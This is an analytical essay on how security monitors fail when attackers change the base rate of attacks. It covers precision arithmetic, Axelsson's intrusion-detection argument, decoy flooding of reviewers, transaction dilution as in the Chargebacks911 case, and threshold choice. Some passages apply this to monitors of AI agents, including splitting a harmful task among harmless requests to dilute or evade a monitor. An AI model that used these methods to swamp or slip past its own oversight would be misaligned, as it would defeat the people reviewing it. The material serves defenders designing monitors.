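# How safety monitors fail when attackers control the base rate of attacks

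## Attack rates, error rates and what an alarm is worth

A monitor examines activity and flags what looks like an attack. It can be automated, human, or both. Banks run monitors over payments, email providers over incoming mail, companies over network traffic, and AI developers over requests to their models. Monitors miss some attacks and flag some harmless activity. How much these mistakes matter depends on the attack rate, or base rate, which is the share of examined activity that is an attack.

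Operators set a monitor's sensitivity for the attack rate they expect, and hire enough reviewers to handle the flags they expect. But attackers can choose how many attacks to send and when. They can send many more if they can launch them easily, or hold them back if they are patient. Either choice moves the attack rate away from the operator's estimate, and the monitor can then fail even though each attack is as easy to recognise as before.

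Real attack rates vary widely. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) and the European Central Bank put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at about 0.002% of the value of transactions in 2024. The security company Kaspersky (2026) classed 44.99% of the world's email in 2025 as spam. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the first is a share of money rather than of payments, but the second is more than 20,000 times larger. If a fraud monitor and a spam filter had identical error rates, the spam filter's flags would be far more likely to be correct.

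### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

An automatic monitor typically gives each piece of activity a suspicion score and raises a flag when the score reaches a threshold that the operator chooses. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a current version for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps and can use tools such as email. A second model reads the record of the agent's work as it proceeds and scores it from 1 to 10. A score that reaches the threshold triggers an audit, and the operator can adjust the threshold to suit how many reviewers are available.

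Older computer network monitors work in much the same way when they look for anomalies, meaning departures from a model of normal behaviour. Others look for signatures, which are fixed patterns from earlier attacks. Signature-based monitors generally have no threshold to adjust, since an event either matches a pattern or does not.

Two figures describe how well a monitor tells attacks from harmless activity. The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of attacks that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless activity that it flags. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, write these as the conditional probabilities of an alarm given an intrusion and given no intrusion. An engineer can therefore measure the first on a set of attacks and the second on a set of harmless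 events, and neither measurement depends on the attack rate.

Lowering the threshold generally raises both the share of attacks the monitor catches and the share of harmless actions it flags. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first against the second for every possible threshold, from the point where the monitor flags nothing to the point where it flags everything.

Papers define "false alarm rate" in different ways, as Erbacher (2022) found in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*. Some divide the false flags by all harmless events, as above. Others divide them by all flags, and a few use the share of attacks that the monitor missed, though a missed attack raises no alarm. Definitions of "detection rate" are no more consistent. So a "false alarm rate" of 50% could mean that the monitor flags half of all harmless events, or that half of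 its flags are mistaken, which would be a very good result in most settings.

### Precision

For the reviewer who opens a flag, the figure that counts is precision, the share of flags that are real attacks. It follows from the two error figures and the attack rate. Write p for the attack rate, D for the detection rate and F for the false-positive rate, and take N pieces of activity. Attacks make up pN of them, and the monitor flags a share D of these, which gives pDN true flags. The other (1 − p)N are harmless, and the monitor flags a share F of those, which gives (1 − p)FN false flags. Precision is the true flags divided by all flags, and N cancels:

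precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for getting from the probability of a flag given an attack to the probability of an attack given a flag. Dividing the true flags by the false ones gives a form that is easier to read:

true flags / false flags = (D / F) × (p / (1 − p))

The first factor depends on the monitor and its threshold. The second is the ratio of attacks to harmless activity, which depends on who is using the system. When attacks are rare, the second factor is nearly p, so halving the attack rate roughly halves the number of true flags per false flag.

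### A monitor with a million sessions a day

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions a day and 100 of them are attacks, an attack rate of 0.01%. Its monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Its reviewers can examine 1,200 flags a day.

The monitor catches 90 of the 100 attacks. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, or about 1,000. The reviewers receive about 1,090 flags, just within their capacity. Precision is 90 divided by 1,090, or about 8%, so about eleven in twelve flags are false even though the monitor's error rates look excellent on their own.

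The table keeps the total at a million sessions and changes only the number of attacks.

| Attacks a day | Attack rate | True flags | False flags | All flags | Precision | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 | 0.9% | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 | 8.3% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 90% | 1,000 |

The detector is the same in all three rows. Precision still moves by a factor of a hundred, because the true flags follow the number of attacks while the false flags come from the harmless traffic, which hardly changes. Precision passes 50% at about 1,110 attacks a day. (All this assumes that attacks and harmless sessions each look the same as before and only the mix changes, a situation that goes by the name of prior shift.)

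The day in the bottom row has the highest precision but by far the worst outcome. The monitor misses 1,000 attacks where it used to miss 10, and it raises more than eight times as many flags as the reviewers can open. An operator who watched only precision would mistake the surge in attacks for an improvement. Precision is also a poor target because, as Cárdenas and colleagues point out, it reaches its maximum when the false-positive rate goes to zero, even if the detection rate goes to zero too. A very high threshold can produce a few accurate flags while missing nearly all attacks.

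At 100 attacks a day, a better detection rate would help the reviewers little. If the monitor caught every attack, precision would rise from 8.3% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current value, with the detection rate still at 90%, would raise precision to 47%.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is even less useful here. The monitor in the example is 99.9% accurate, but one that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate, because it would be wrong only about the 100 attacks. Erbacher objects that accuracy gives harmless events the same weight as attacks, although harmless events are far more common and correctly ignoring one is worth nothing.

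ROC curves can mislead in a similar way. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, describe a detector with a 99% detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. With one attack for every hundred harmless events, it produces 100 false flags for every 99 true ones, even though its ROC curve looks excellent. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and judged that 10% misread their own results by ignoring the base rate. But of the 49 researchers behind those papers who answered a survey, 77% agreed that the mistake is frequent in security research.

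Test collections make this error easy to commit because they contain far more attacks than real traffic does. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can foresee misconduct from an agent's early steps, pairs ethical courses of action with unethical ones, so half of its cases are misconduct. It scores models by F1, an average of precision and recall that is high only when both are. One very small model gets 0.667 in all five subject areas, ahead of several larger ones. A monitor that flagged every case would get the same score when half the cases are bad. At the running example's attack rate, flagging everything would give an F1 of about 0.0002. Pramod and colleagues leave F1 out of their results because it depends on the share of harmful cases, which a benchmark's designers set far above the share in any real deployment.

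### Axelsson's argument

Stefan Axelsson, then at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, gave the classic statement of the problem for computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that an intrusion detection system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. He published a longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, in 2000.

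Both begin with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. The disease affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive greatly outnumber the sick. Most people guess a much higher figure because they neglect how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

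He then imagined a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. He assumed that such a site could write about 1,000,000 audit records, or log entries, in a day. He also assumed one or two attempted intrusions a day, though he conceded that real figures were hard to find, and about ten records with traces of an average intrusion, an estimate from an earlier study of break-ins on one type of system. Two intrusions a day therefore account for 20 records in a million, an attack rate of 2 in 100,000.

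The last premise is about how many false alarms a person will tolerate. The site has one security officer, who probably has other duties and can respond to only a few alarms. Axelsson assumed that this officer would tolerate a "false alarm rate" of about 50%, meaning that half of all alarms are false, though he suspected that most people would already have lost faith in the system at that rate. This is the least supported part of the argument, because no one had run experiments on the question in intrusion detection and he had to rely on studies of power stations, mills and ships.

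Bayes' rule then gives the precision, which Axelsson calls the "Bayesian detection rate". If the system catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is 66%. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, it is 58%. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2% even if the system catches every intrusion. The million daily records make 100,000 events of ten records each, so at that rate the officer would face about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

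Axelsson concluded that a usable system needs a false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000 events. The monitor in the running example has a rate a hundred times higher. When Axelsson compared his requirement with published tests, several real detectors had rates between ten and a thousand times too high. A few came close to meeting it, but he was cautious about those results because the tests used simulated traffic or a single source of data.

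The requirement depends heavily on what counts as an event. Erbacher later calculated the workload for a network that received 2.5 terabytes a day in 2011, using a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of data packets, the small units in which networks carry traffic. The detector would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can clear 12 an hour, the network needs almost 37,000 analysts on every shift. No one would run a monitor like that. A system that judged whole sessions, or merged repeated alarms, would need far fewer people, and Erbacher grants that sessions are less of a problem than packets. Still, when the volume is large enough, a false-positive rate well under 1% can produce far more alarms than analysts can clear, and traffic has grown since 2011.

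Three of Axelsson's premises, the number of records, the traces that an intrusion leaves and the size of the staff, are facts about the site that its owner can count and to some extent change. The number of intrusions is a different sort of quantity, and Axelsson treated it as a doctor treats the incidence of a disease, as a fact of nature that the designer of the test has to accept. He called his probabilities subjective, and he wanted later work to measure them or derive them from a model of how intrusions come about. But he expected intrusions only to become a smaller share of the records, because faster computers would write more records and he doubted that intrusions would increase at the same rate. To change his results, intrusions would have to reach "say 30% or more" of activity, and he thought a site in that state would have a serious problem anyway.

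Axelsson's own formula sets a much lower requirement. Suppose the detection rate is 70% and the false-positive rate is 1 in 1,000, the rate at which he thought no one would care about the alarm any more. Half of the alarms are real once about 143 of the day's 100,000 events are intrusions, an attack rate of 0.14%. That would be a great many break-in attempts for an office with two dozen users if they occurred at random, as illnesses do. But one person with a ready-made attack script could make that many, and Axelsson's paper lists this kind of attacker among the threats. A few years later, Cárdenas and colleagues dropped the premise that attacks arrive at a rate no one chooses. They count the base rate among the quantities that an intruder can partly control, by choosing how often to attack.

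## Four ways an attacker can change the attack rate

An attacker controls the attack rate to the extent that their decisions about how much activity to send, and when, change the share of activity that is an attack. The test for control is what the rate would be if this one person, or this group acting together, had decided differently. In the running example of 100 attacks in a million sessions, a gang behind 90 of the attacks could cut the rate by nine tenths by stopping for a day. Someone behind a single attack could cut it by only a hundredth, because attackers can withdraw only their own attacks, but they could still raise it a great deal by adding as many attacks as their resources allow.

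Changing the attack rate differs from evasion, which means changing how an attack looks so that the monitor gives it a lower score. Evasion lowers the detection rate, and it can work with a single attack. An attacker who changes only the attack rate can leave both of the monitor's error rates unchanged. Changing the attack rate also differs from data poisoning, in which the attacker feeds a detector misleading examples so that it learns to score activity wrongly. The attack rate can also drift unintentionally, for instance when honest customers stay at home over a holiday and attacks become a larger share of the remaining activity.

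Whether an attack is dilution or evasion can depend on what counts as one piece of activity, as Axelsson's requirement did. Pramod and colleagues built 582 test conversations in which a user splits a harmful task into small steps, with a harmless request in about half of the gaps between the steps. If the monitor judges each message separately, the extra requests make harmful messages a smaller share of the total, which is dilution. If it judges whole conversations, there are as many harmful ones as before but each looks more innocent, which is evasion.

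### What each move changes

An attacker can send more real attacks, hold attacks back, add harmless traffic, or send decoys, which are activity meant to raise flags and use up reviewers' time. The table applies each move to the running example, where the monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It assumes every decoy raises a flag.

| Move | Attacks a day | Attack share | Flags a day | Precision |
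|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.01% | 1,090 | 8.3% |
| Send 900 more real attacks | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,900 | 47% |
| Send 1,000 harmless decoys | 100 | just under 0.01% | 2,090 | 4.3% |
| Hold back 90 attacks | 10 | 0.001% | 1,009 | 0.9% |
| Add 1,000,000 ordinary sessions | 100 | 0.005% | 2,090 | 4.3% |

The reviewers can open 1,200 flags a day, and every move except holding back produces more than that. A thousand decoys add as many flags to the queue as a million ordinary sessions, so an attacker who only wants to keep reviewers busy has little reason to add ordinary traffic. Dilution is more useful when someone bases decisions on the share of sessions that are attacks. The attacker can then add bland traffic that never raises a flag, which lowers that share without changing the flag count or the precision.

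The precision in the decoy row depends on labeling decoys as harmless. They roughly double the false-positive rate because they look more suspicious than ordinary traffic. If the decoys were crude but real attacks that the attacker expected the monitor to catch, the day would have 1,100 attacks and precision would be 52%, but the queue would be the same length.

Raising the attack rate also takes far less traffic than lowering it by dilution. A tenfold increase takes about 900 extra attack sessions, while a tenfold decrease takes nine million harmless ones. But on a small enough system, such as one shop's payment account, dilution needs only a few thousand transactions.

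### Repeated attempts

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of attacks, and each attempt has the same 1% chance of slipping past it whatever happened to the others. The monitor catches all of n attempts with probability 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one miss is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of evading the monitor at least once. The chance reaches 50% at 69 attempts and 95% at 300. If the operator improved the detection rate from 99% to 99.9%, the attacker would need about ten times as many attempts for the same chance.

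How much a single miss matters depends on the attack. An intruder who wants one customer database may need only one miss. A spammer needs thousands of messages to get through, so they care about the average number of misses, which is 1% of the messages they send.

Making more attempts also gives the defender more evidence. The same 100 attempts raise 99 flags on average, and at least one is practically certain to be flagged. If the operator closes each account at its first flag, an attacker who makes one attempt per account needs 100 accounts on average for each success and loses 99 of them. An attack that takes two steps from the same account, each with an independent 1% chance of passing, needs 10,000 accounts on average.

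Whether that stops an attacker depends on the price of an account. *Identity Amortization* (2026), a study of what it costs to run many false identities, takes its prices from an older study of Google accounts by Thomas and colleagues. Verification codes sent by phone cost $140 per thousand, or 14 cents per account. An email address and a solved CAPTCHA, the puzzle meant to keep out automated sign-ups, add just over half a cent, bringing the total to about 15 cents per account.

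Attackers can pay less by using one SIM card for several accounts. Thomas and colleagues found that 58% of abusive accounts belonged to groups of five or more linked by shared phone numbers or similar connections, and *Identity Amortization* assumes that one card can support five accounts. At the lowest SIM price, this cuts the cost to about 3 cents per account, less than a quarter of what an honest user with one account pays in the model.

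Stronger checks raise an attacker's costs far more. *SoK: The Ghost Trilemma* (2023), a review of ways to tell real users from fake ones, lists fake identity documents at $200 each and fake credit cards at $25 to $300. The table below multiplies these prices by the number of accounts an attacker needs per success.

| What each account requires | Price per account | Cost per success, 99% detection | Cost per success, 99.9% detection |
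|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of a SIM card | 3 cents | $3 | $34 |
| A phone verification code | 15 cents | $15 | $146 |
| A fake credit card | $25–300 | $2,500–30,000 | $25,000–300,000 |
| A fake identity document | $200 | $20,000 | $200,000 |

An attack worth $100 would be profitable at the phone prices if the monitor caught 99% of attempts. At 99.9%, it would be profitable only with shared SIM cards. With a document check, it would be unprofitable at either rate unless the attacker could use one document for many accounts. So a mediocre monitor behind an expensive sign-up can protect better than a very good one behind a free sign-up, although honest users have to go through the expensive sign-up too.

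Phone checks have also become easier to get around. Some websites offer disposable phone numbers that anyone can use to receive a code. *Your Code is 0000* (2023), a study of these sites, found millions of messages a year for creating fake accounts, up from thousands in the last available measurement, from 2018. Some of the sites' operators seemed to have strong ties to markets that sell already verified accounts. The online services that sent codes to these numbers, including Google and Facebook, had no effective protection.

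### Waiting for another signal

The account arithmetic assumes that the first flag closes the account immediately. If a reviewer has to check the flag first, the attacker may be able to make all 100 attempts from one account in the meantime. But in the running example, automatic closure would also close the accounts behind about 1,000 harmless sessions a day.

Ogut, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan studied this dilemma in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*. They proposed waiting-time policies, which set how long an operator should wait after a signal before acting on it. They derived the best such policy, and because it is hard to use in practice, they also derived a simpler "myopic" one. In their simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the best one and did better than common alternatives such as "m-strike" rules, which act after a fixed number of signals.

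A second signal can make it much more likely that a flagged account belongs to an attacker. By Bayes' rule, each flag multiplies the odds that it does by D/F, which is 900 for the monitor in the running example. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, the odds are about 90 to 1,000 after one flag and 81 to 1 after a second, independent flag, so about 99% of the accounts with two flags belong to attackers.

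Treating repeated flags on the same user as independent overstates how much the operator learns from them. A pharmacist whose questions about poisons raise a flag on Monday will probably raise another on Tuesday, and the second flag gives the operator little new information.

Waiting for more flags before closing an account also lets an attacker get more successes from each account. With 99% detection and closure at the first flag, an attacker who keeps using each account until it closes gets one success per 99 accounts. If closure takes three flags, the attacker gets one per 33. An attacker who knows the rule can also drop each account after two flags and return to it later if old flags expire. The right waiting time depends on the proportion of hackers among the users, which an attacker can change by buying more accounts at 15 cents each.

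### When misses are correlated

The 63% figure also assumes that attempts are independent, which is often not true of software. A detector usually gives the same input the same score each time. Suppose a monitor always catches 99% of the types of attack in circulation and always misses the other 1%. Its detection rate is still 99% if all types are equally common. But an attacker who picks one type at random and sends it 100 times has only a 1% chance of getting anything through, and in that case all 100 attempts succeed.

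The monitor misses an average of one in 100 attempts whether its misses are independent or correlated. Correlation hurts an attacker who has only one version of the attack, but it greatly helps one who can vary the attack and see which version worked. Finding a version that the monitor misses still takes 100 accounts on average, but the attacker can then repeat it from the same account, which stays open because the monitor doesn't flag it. At 15 cents an account, the attacker pays about $15 once rather than $15 for each success.

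This is the main weakness in the argument that closing accounts makes it expensive to attack in volume. The operator's best response is to learn about missed attacks from a source other than the monitor, such as victims' complaints. One confirmed miss may then be enough for the operator to block that whole type of attack, so the attacker's profit depends on how long the complaint takes to arrive.

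### Card testing

Automated testing of payment cards is perhaps the clearest real case of attack by volume. Criminals with long lists of stolen or guessed card details do not know which ones work, so they run scripts that submit payments, often small ones, and keep the details of any card for which the bank approves the payment. Card networks call this enumeration when the script works through possible card numbers, expiry dates and security codes. The criminal loses very little when a payment is declined and can try again with the next card number.

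According to its *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026), Visa blocked 13% more separate enumeration attacks in the second half of 2025, while losses from enumeration were 16% lower than in the same months of 2024. For the first half of 2026, Visa (2026) reported that enumeration volume rose 35% over a year. It blocked 200% more enumeration transactions than in the previous six months, and related losses fell 21.4% over the year. Visa believes AI helps criminals carry out existing kinds of fraud faster and on a larger scale, but has not created new kinds.

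So more attempts do not always mean more harm, which supports the objection that volume gives the defender evidence. A network that processes payments at many shops can detect a script that tries a few cards at each. But these are Visa's own figures, and none is a detection rate, because Visa cannot count tests it failed to recognise. Blocked transactions would rise with the number of attempts even if the monitor had not improved. The fall in losses is better evidence, though losses lag behind the testing because criminals can keep a working card number and use it later. Visa (2025) describes separate defences for the slow phase, when Visa tries to find exposed cards before anyone exploits them, and the fast phase, when criminals try to turn the cards into money.

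Card testing can also push the attack rate at a single merchant far above what a fraud team would normally plan for. According to a 2025 fact sheet, Visa's monitoring programme sets limits for card testing at 20% of a merchant's authorisation requests and 300,000 such requests a month. (An authorisation request is a request for the cardholder's bank to approve a payment.) If one request in five were a card test, the monitor in the running example would have a precision above 99% but would still miss 30,000 of every 300,000 tests.

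### Diluting a dispute ratio

Payment networks also monitor merchants, and they use the attack share itself as the suspicion score. A cardholder who did not authorise a charge, or never received the goods, can ask the bank for a chargeback, which reverses the charge. The network divides a merchant's chargebacks by its transactions, and a high ratio can lead to closer monitoring, penalties and the loss of the merchant's account. A dishonest merchant can reduce the ratio by defrauding fewer people or by adding transactions that nobody will dispute.

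The arithmetic is simple. With C chargebacks and T transactions, a merchant that adds x undisputed ones has a ratio of C / (T + x). To get below a limit r, it needs

x > C/r − T

A merchant with 10,000 sales and 200 chargebacks in a month has a chargeback ratio of 2%. One limit that card networks have used applies to merchants with at least 100 chargebacks a month and a ratio of at least 0.9%. To get below 0.9% honestly, the merchant has to cut its chargebacks to 89. It can also get below 0.9% by adding 12,223 tiny transactions, without reducing its chargebacks.

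Chargebacks911, a company that helps merchants contest chargebacks, allegedly sold this as a service. In April 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Florida's attorney general sued the company and its founders, Gary Cardone and Monica Eaton. Their *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Statutory Relief* (2023) made two main allegations. One was that the company had sent banks misleading screenshots to defeat customers' disputes. The other concerned "Value-Added Promotions", a service it offered from 2013 to 2019.

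According to the complaint, Chargebacks911 used prepaid gift cards to run payments of, for example, $1.95 through its clients' merchant accounts. It linked each payment to a real or prospective customer, who received an email offering a promotional credit. Few people claimed the credit, but every payment counted towards the merchant's total. The company also calculated how many payments a client needed by the end of the month. In one email the FTC quoted, Cardone told a client it needed 6,775 to reach a target ratio of 2.75%.

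An internal manual gave the purpose as "to reduce or dilute the chargeback ratio by increasing the transaction count". The FTC counted more than 30 merchants and over four million transactions. Chargebacks911 typically charged $1 to $2 per transaction and took in more than $6 million. At those prices, the merchant in the example above would pay about $12,000 to $24,000 to stay below the limit for that month.

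Diluting traffic can itself look suspicious. In 2017 Cardone worried that a client was running too many payments too late in the month, which might alert its bank, and another client asked for a slower "drip". Cardone claimed in an email quoted in the complaint that the company had got one large client out of a programme for merchants with excessive chargebacks. But Cardone was selling the service, and the complaint does not measure how much longer the method kept fraudulent merchants in business.

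The case settled in November 2023, so the allegations never went to trial. The order, which needed a judge's approval, barred the defendants from serving certain high-risk clients and from using techniques like Value-Added Promotions to help clients avoid fraud monitoring. They also had to pay Florida $100,000 in penalties and $50,000 in legal costs. The company said the settlement was "not an admission of wrongdoing", according to *FTC Bars Chargebacks911 From Using Deceptive Practices* on the payments news site PYMNTS.

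Others have used the same trick. *Shell game?* (FTC, 2013) describes defendants who allegedly took one or three cents from people's bank accounts several times, refunded the money at once, and then took $30 without permission. Each tiny debit made the share of returned debits look smaller. In December 2023 the US Justice Department announced civil and criminal cases against fraud networks, and alleged that several had hidden unauthorised charges among large numbers of sham "microtransactions". One of the civil cases ended with court orders that permanently barred ten people and companies from operating the scheme.

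Visa's current ratio still counts transactions rather than money, so a $1.95 payment dilutes it as much as a $1,000 one. The ratio covers sales where the card is not physically present, and it is the number of fraud reports and disputes divided by the number of settled payments. In the United States, Canada, the European Union and the Asia-Pacific region, Visa calls a merchant excessive if it has at least 1,500 reports and disputes combined in a month and a ratio at or above the limit. Visa lowered that limit from 2.2% to 1.5% on 1 April 2026.

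The lower limit does make dilution harder. A merchant with 80,000 payments and 2,000 reports and disputes has a ratio of 2.5%. It would have needed about 10,900 extra payments to get below the old limit of 2.2%, and now needs about 53,300 to get below 1.5%.

A ratio based on money would be harder to change with tiny payments. Suppose the merchant with 10,000 sales charged $90 for each. Adding 12,223 payments of $1.95 would lower the disputed share of its revenue only from 2% to 1.95%. The merchant could make a few large sham sales instead, but it would need more money to put through the account, and a bank may notice large sales more easily.

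A limit on the number of disputes alone would be immune to dilution, but it would also catch any honest merchant that was big enough. Visa flags a merchant only if it exceeds the limits on both the count and the ratio. This protects large honest merchants, but a fraudulent merchant can avoid being flagged by getting below either limit. It can dilute the ratio, or it can spread the disputes over several companies, each with fewer than 1,500.

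### Hard cases

Suppose someone publishes a working attack and 1,000 strangers try it on the same day. In the running example, this raises the attack rate about elevenfold. None of the strangers controls the rate, because any one of them could have chosen not to attack without changing it noticeably. The person who published the attack might have controlled it, if the strangers would not have attacked without the publication.

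Chargebacks911's advertising suggests a similar case. The FTC quoted its claim that more than 80% of consumers who request chargebacks are committing "friendly fraud", meaning that they give a false reason to get their money back. The company had an interest in a high figure, but if it were right, a merchant could face a high rate of fraud from thousands of customers acting alone. Its reviewers would be just as busy as under a coordinated flood, but closing one customer's account would barely reduce the fraud, and no single opponent would be watching how the merchant reacted. The rate could still depend on the merchant's decisions even though no attacker had chosen it, because many customers might respond to the same change, such as a new refund policy.

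Careless users can also flood reviewers with flags. If a company's faulty program retries a failed login 50,000 times overnight, the flags may overwhelm them as much as decoys would, although nobody is attacking or controlling the attack rate in the sense used here. The difference matters most for the remedy, because a careless user will usually fix the program when asked, while an attacker will look for a way around the block. The operator may be unable to tell whether the flood is an accident or an attack until somebody finds the cause. A patient attacker can also wait for such an accident and send a real attack while the reviewers are busy.

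An attacker's control over the attack rate also depends on where the operator measures it. A script that tests 300,000 cards at one shop may account for a fifth of that shop's authorisation requests but a negligible share of the card network's. The attacker then controls the rate that the shop's monitor faces but barely affects the rate across the network. Dilution works the same way, since a few thousand sham payments can greatly change one merchant's ratio without visibly changing the network's.

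## Detection thresholds that assume an attack rate

An operator who sets a threshold balances missed attacks against false alarms, and the best balance depends on how common attacks are. An attacker can therefore turn a well-chosen threshold into a bad one by changing the attack rate, without tampering with the monitor.

### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Suppose a miss costs the operator M, a false alarm costs A, and correct decisions cost nothing. With p, D and F as before, the average cost per session is

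p(1 − D)M + (1 − p)FA

Provost and Fawcett (2001), in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, use this formula to compare detectors. It also leads to the best threshold for a single detector. Take all the sessions that get one particular score s. Let g(s) be how often that score occurs among attacks, and h(s) how often it occurs among harmless sessions. Leaving these sessions alone costs p × g(s) × M, because some of them are attacks. Flagging them costs (1 − p) × h(s) × A, because the rest are harmless. The operator should flag them when leaving them alone would cost more, which is when

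g(s) / h(s) > ((1 − p) / p) × (A / M)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the score is among attacks than among harmless sessions. It depends only on the monitor and on what the two kinds of session look like. The right side contains the attack rate, and when attacks are rare, halving that rate doubles the likelihood ratio a session needs before it is worth flagging.

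Some monitors output a probability of attack instead of a raw score. For these monitors, a rule in Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, implies flagging a session when that probability is at least A / (A + M), where A is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a miss. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, so the operator should flag a session even when it is 99% likely to be harmless. Elkan's example is a bank that reasonably refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

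Elkan's rule depends on the attack rate, even though the rate does not appear in it explicitly. The rule uses the probability that a session is an attack. Calculating that probability with Bayes' rule requires assuming an attack rate, and if the real rate is different, all the probabilities are wrong.

### What a wrong attack rate costs

Consider a monitor whose scores follow two bell curves. Harmless sessions have an average score of 0 and attacks an average of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A miss costs as much as 100 false alarms. The likelihood ratio for a score s is then e^(3s − 4.5), and the best threshold is

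s = 1.5 + ⅓ ln((1 − p) / 100p)

An operator who expects 1 attack in 10,000 sessions should set the threshold at about 3.04. The monitor then catches 49% of attacks and flags 0.12% of harmless sessions. An operator who expects 1 in 100 should set it at about 1.50, which catches 93% of attacks and flags 6.7% of harmless sessions. (This monitor is weaker than the one in the running example.)

The table gives results for a million sessions when the expected attack rate is right and when it is wrong. The unit of loss is one false alarm.

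| Rate the operator expects | Actual rate | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 51 | 1,200 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 5,140 | 1,190 | 515,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 664 | 66,600 | 133,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 67,200 | 67,900 |

If attackers send 100 times as many attacks as the operator expected, the cost rises from 6,300 to 515,000. Even the best threshold for the new rate would leave a cost of 133,000. The other 382,000 comes from keeping the old threshold, which lets through 5,140 attacks instead of 664.

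Smaller changes in the attack rate do much less damage. If the rate doubles, the old threshold costs about 5% more than the best one. If the rate rises tenfold, the old threshold costs about 50% more, and if it rises a hundredfold, nearly four times as much. A fixed threshold can therefore handle ordinary fluctuations, but it becomes risky when someone can change the rate by a factor of ten or more, as a card-testing script can at a single shop.

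The opposite mistake, expecting too many attacks, raises the cost by a larger factor. An operator who expects 1 attack in 100 and gets 1 in 10,000 incurs almost 11 times the cost of the best threshold, nearly all of it from 67,000 false alarms. The reviewers in the running example can open only 1,200 flags a day. In practice, the backlog would force the operator to raise the threshold long before the cost calculation prompted a change.

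### The spam rate inside a spam filter

Paul Graham built one of the best-known early spam filters, described in *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002). The program counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones, then used these counts to estimate the probability that a message containing the word was spam. For each new message, it combined the probabilities of the fifteen most informative words and treated the message as spam if the result was above 0.9.

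Graham divided each count by the number of messages in its own collection, so the proportion of spam in the user's mail had no effect on the result. This is equivalent to assuming that half of all mail is spam. He later explained in *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003) that the proportion of spam in his mail varied so much from day to day, and even hour to hour, that it "seemed worthless as a predictor". He added that using the real proportion could improve a filter where it was consistently very high or very low, though the operator would have to track it by time of day.

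If half of all mail is spam, a cut-off of 0.9 means that the words in a message must be at least nine times likelier in spam than in legitimate mail. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, a comparison of two filtering methods, connects the cut-off to costs. It flags a message when the odds that it is spam exceed λ, where λ is how many times worse it is to block a legitimate message than to let a spam through. A cut-off of 0.9 corresponds to a λ of 9. (With email, the false alarm is the expensive mistake, the reverse of the example above.)

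Fawcett (2003), in *"In Vivo" Spam Filtering*, found that the share of email that is spam varies widely over time. He had no complete record of one person's mail over a year, so he combined an archive of spam from 2002 with legitimate mail he had saved himself. The weekly share of spam ranged from about 67% to 99%. In another person's mail over a single month, the daily share ranged from 32% to 90%. Fawcett concluded that "No fixed prior will be correct", where the prior is the spam rate a filter assumes before it looks at a message.

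Suppose blocking a legitimate message is ten times as bad as missing a spam, the ratio Fawcett used. A filter should then require a likelihood ratio of about 21 to block a message on the day with 32% spam, but only 1.1 on the day with 90% spam. A filter that always requires 9 would block too much legitimate mail on the first day and let through too much spam on the second.

The effect on Graham's filter was probably small. He wrote that the exact cut-off hardly mattered because few messages scored near the middle. In one month the filter missed 4 of about 1,750 spams. One of the four scored 0.88, and any assumed spam rate above about 55% would have lifted it over the cut-off. The assumed rate changes the result only in doubtful cases, so it matters most for a monitor that has many of them, like the one with the overlapping bell curves.

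### The fraud rate inside the training data

Fraud detectors often learn from past transactions labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. Because fraud is rare, a detector may learn to label every transaction legitimate. Engineers often address this by undersampling, which means discarding legitimate examples at random until the two classes are closer in size. The training data then has a far higher attack rate than the transactions the detector will check in use.

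Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, worked out how much this distorts the results. If the engineer keeps a share β of the harmless examples, a session whose true probability of being an attack is q appears to have a probability of

q / (q + β(1 − q))

If 1 session in 10,000 is an attack, balancing the classes means keeping only one of every 9,999 harmless sessions. A monitor trained on the balanced data would then assign a 99% probability of attack to a session whose actual probability is 1%.

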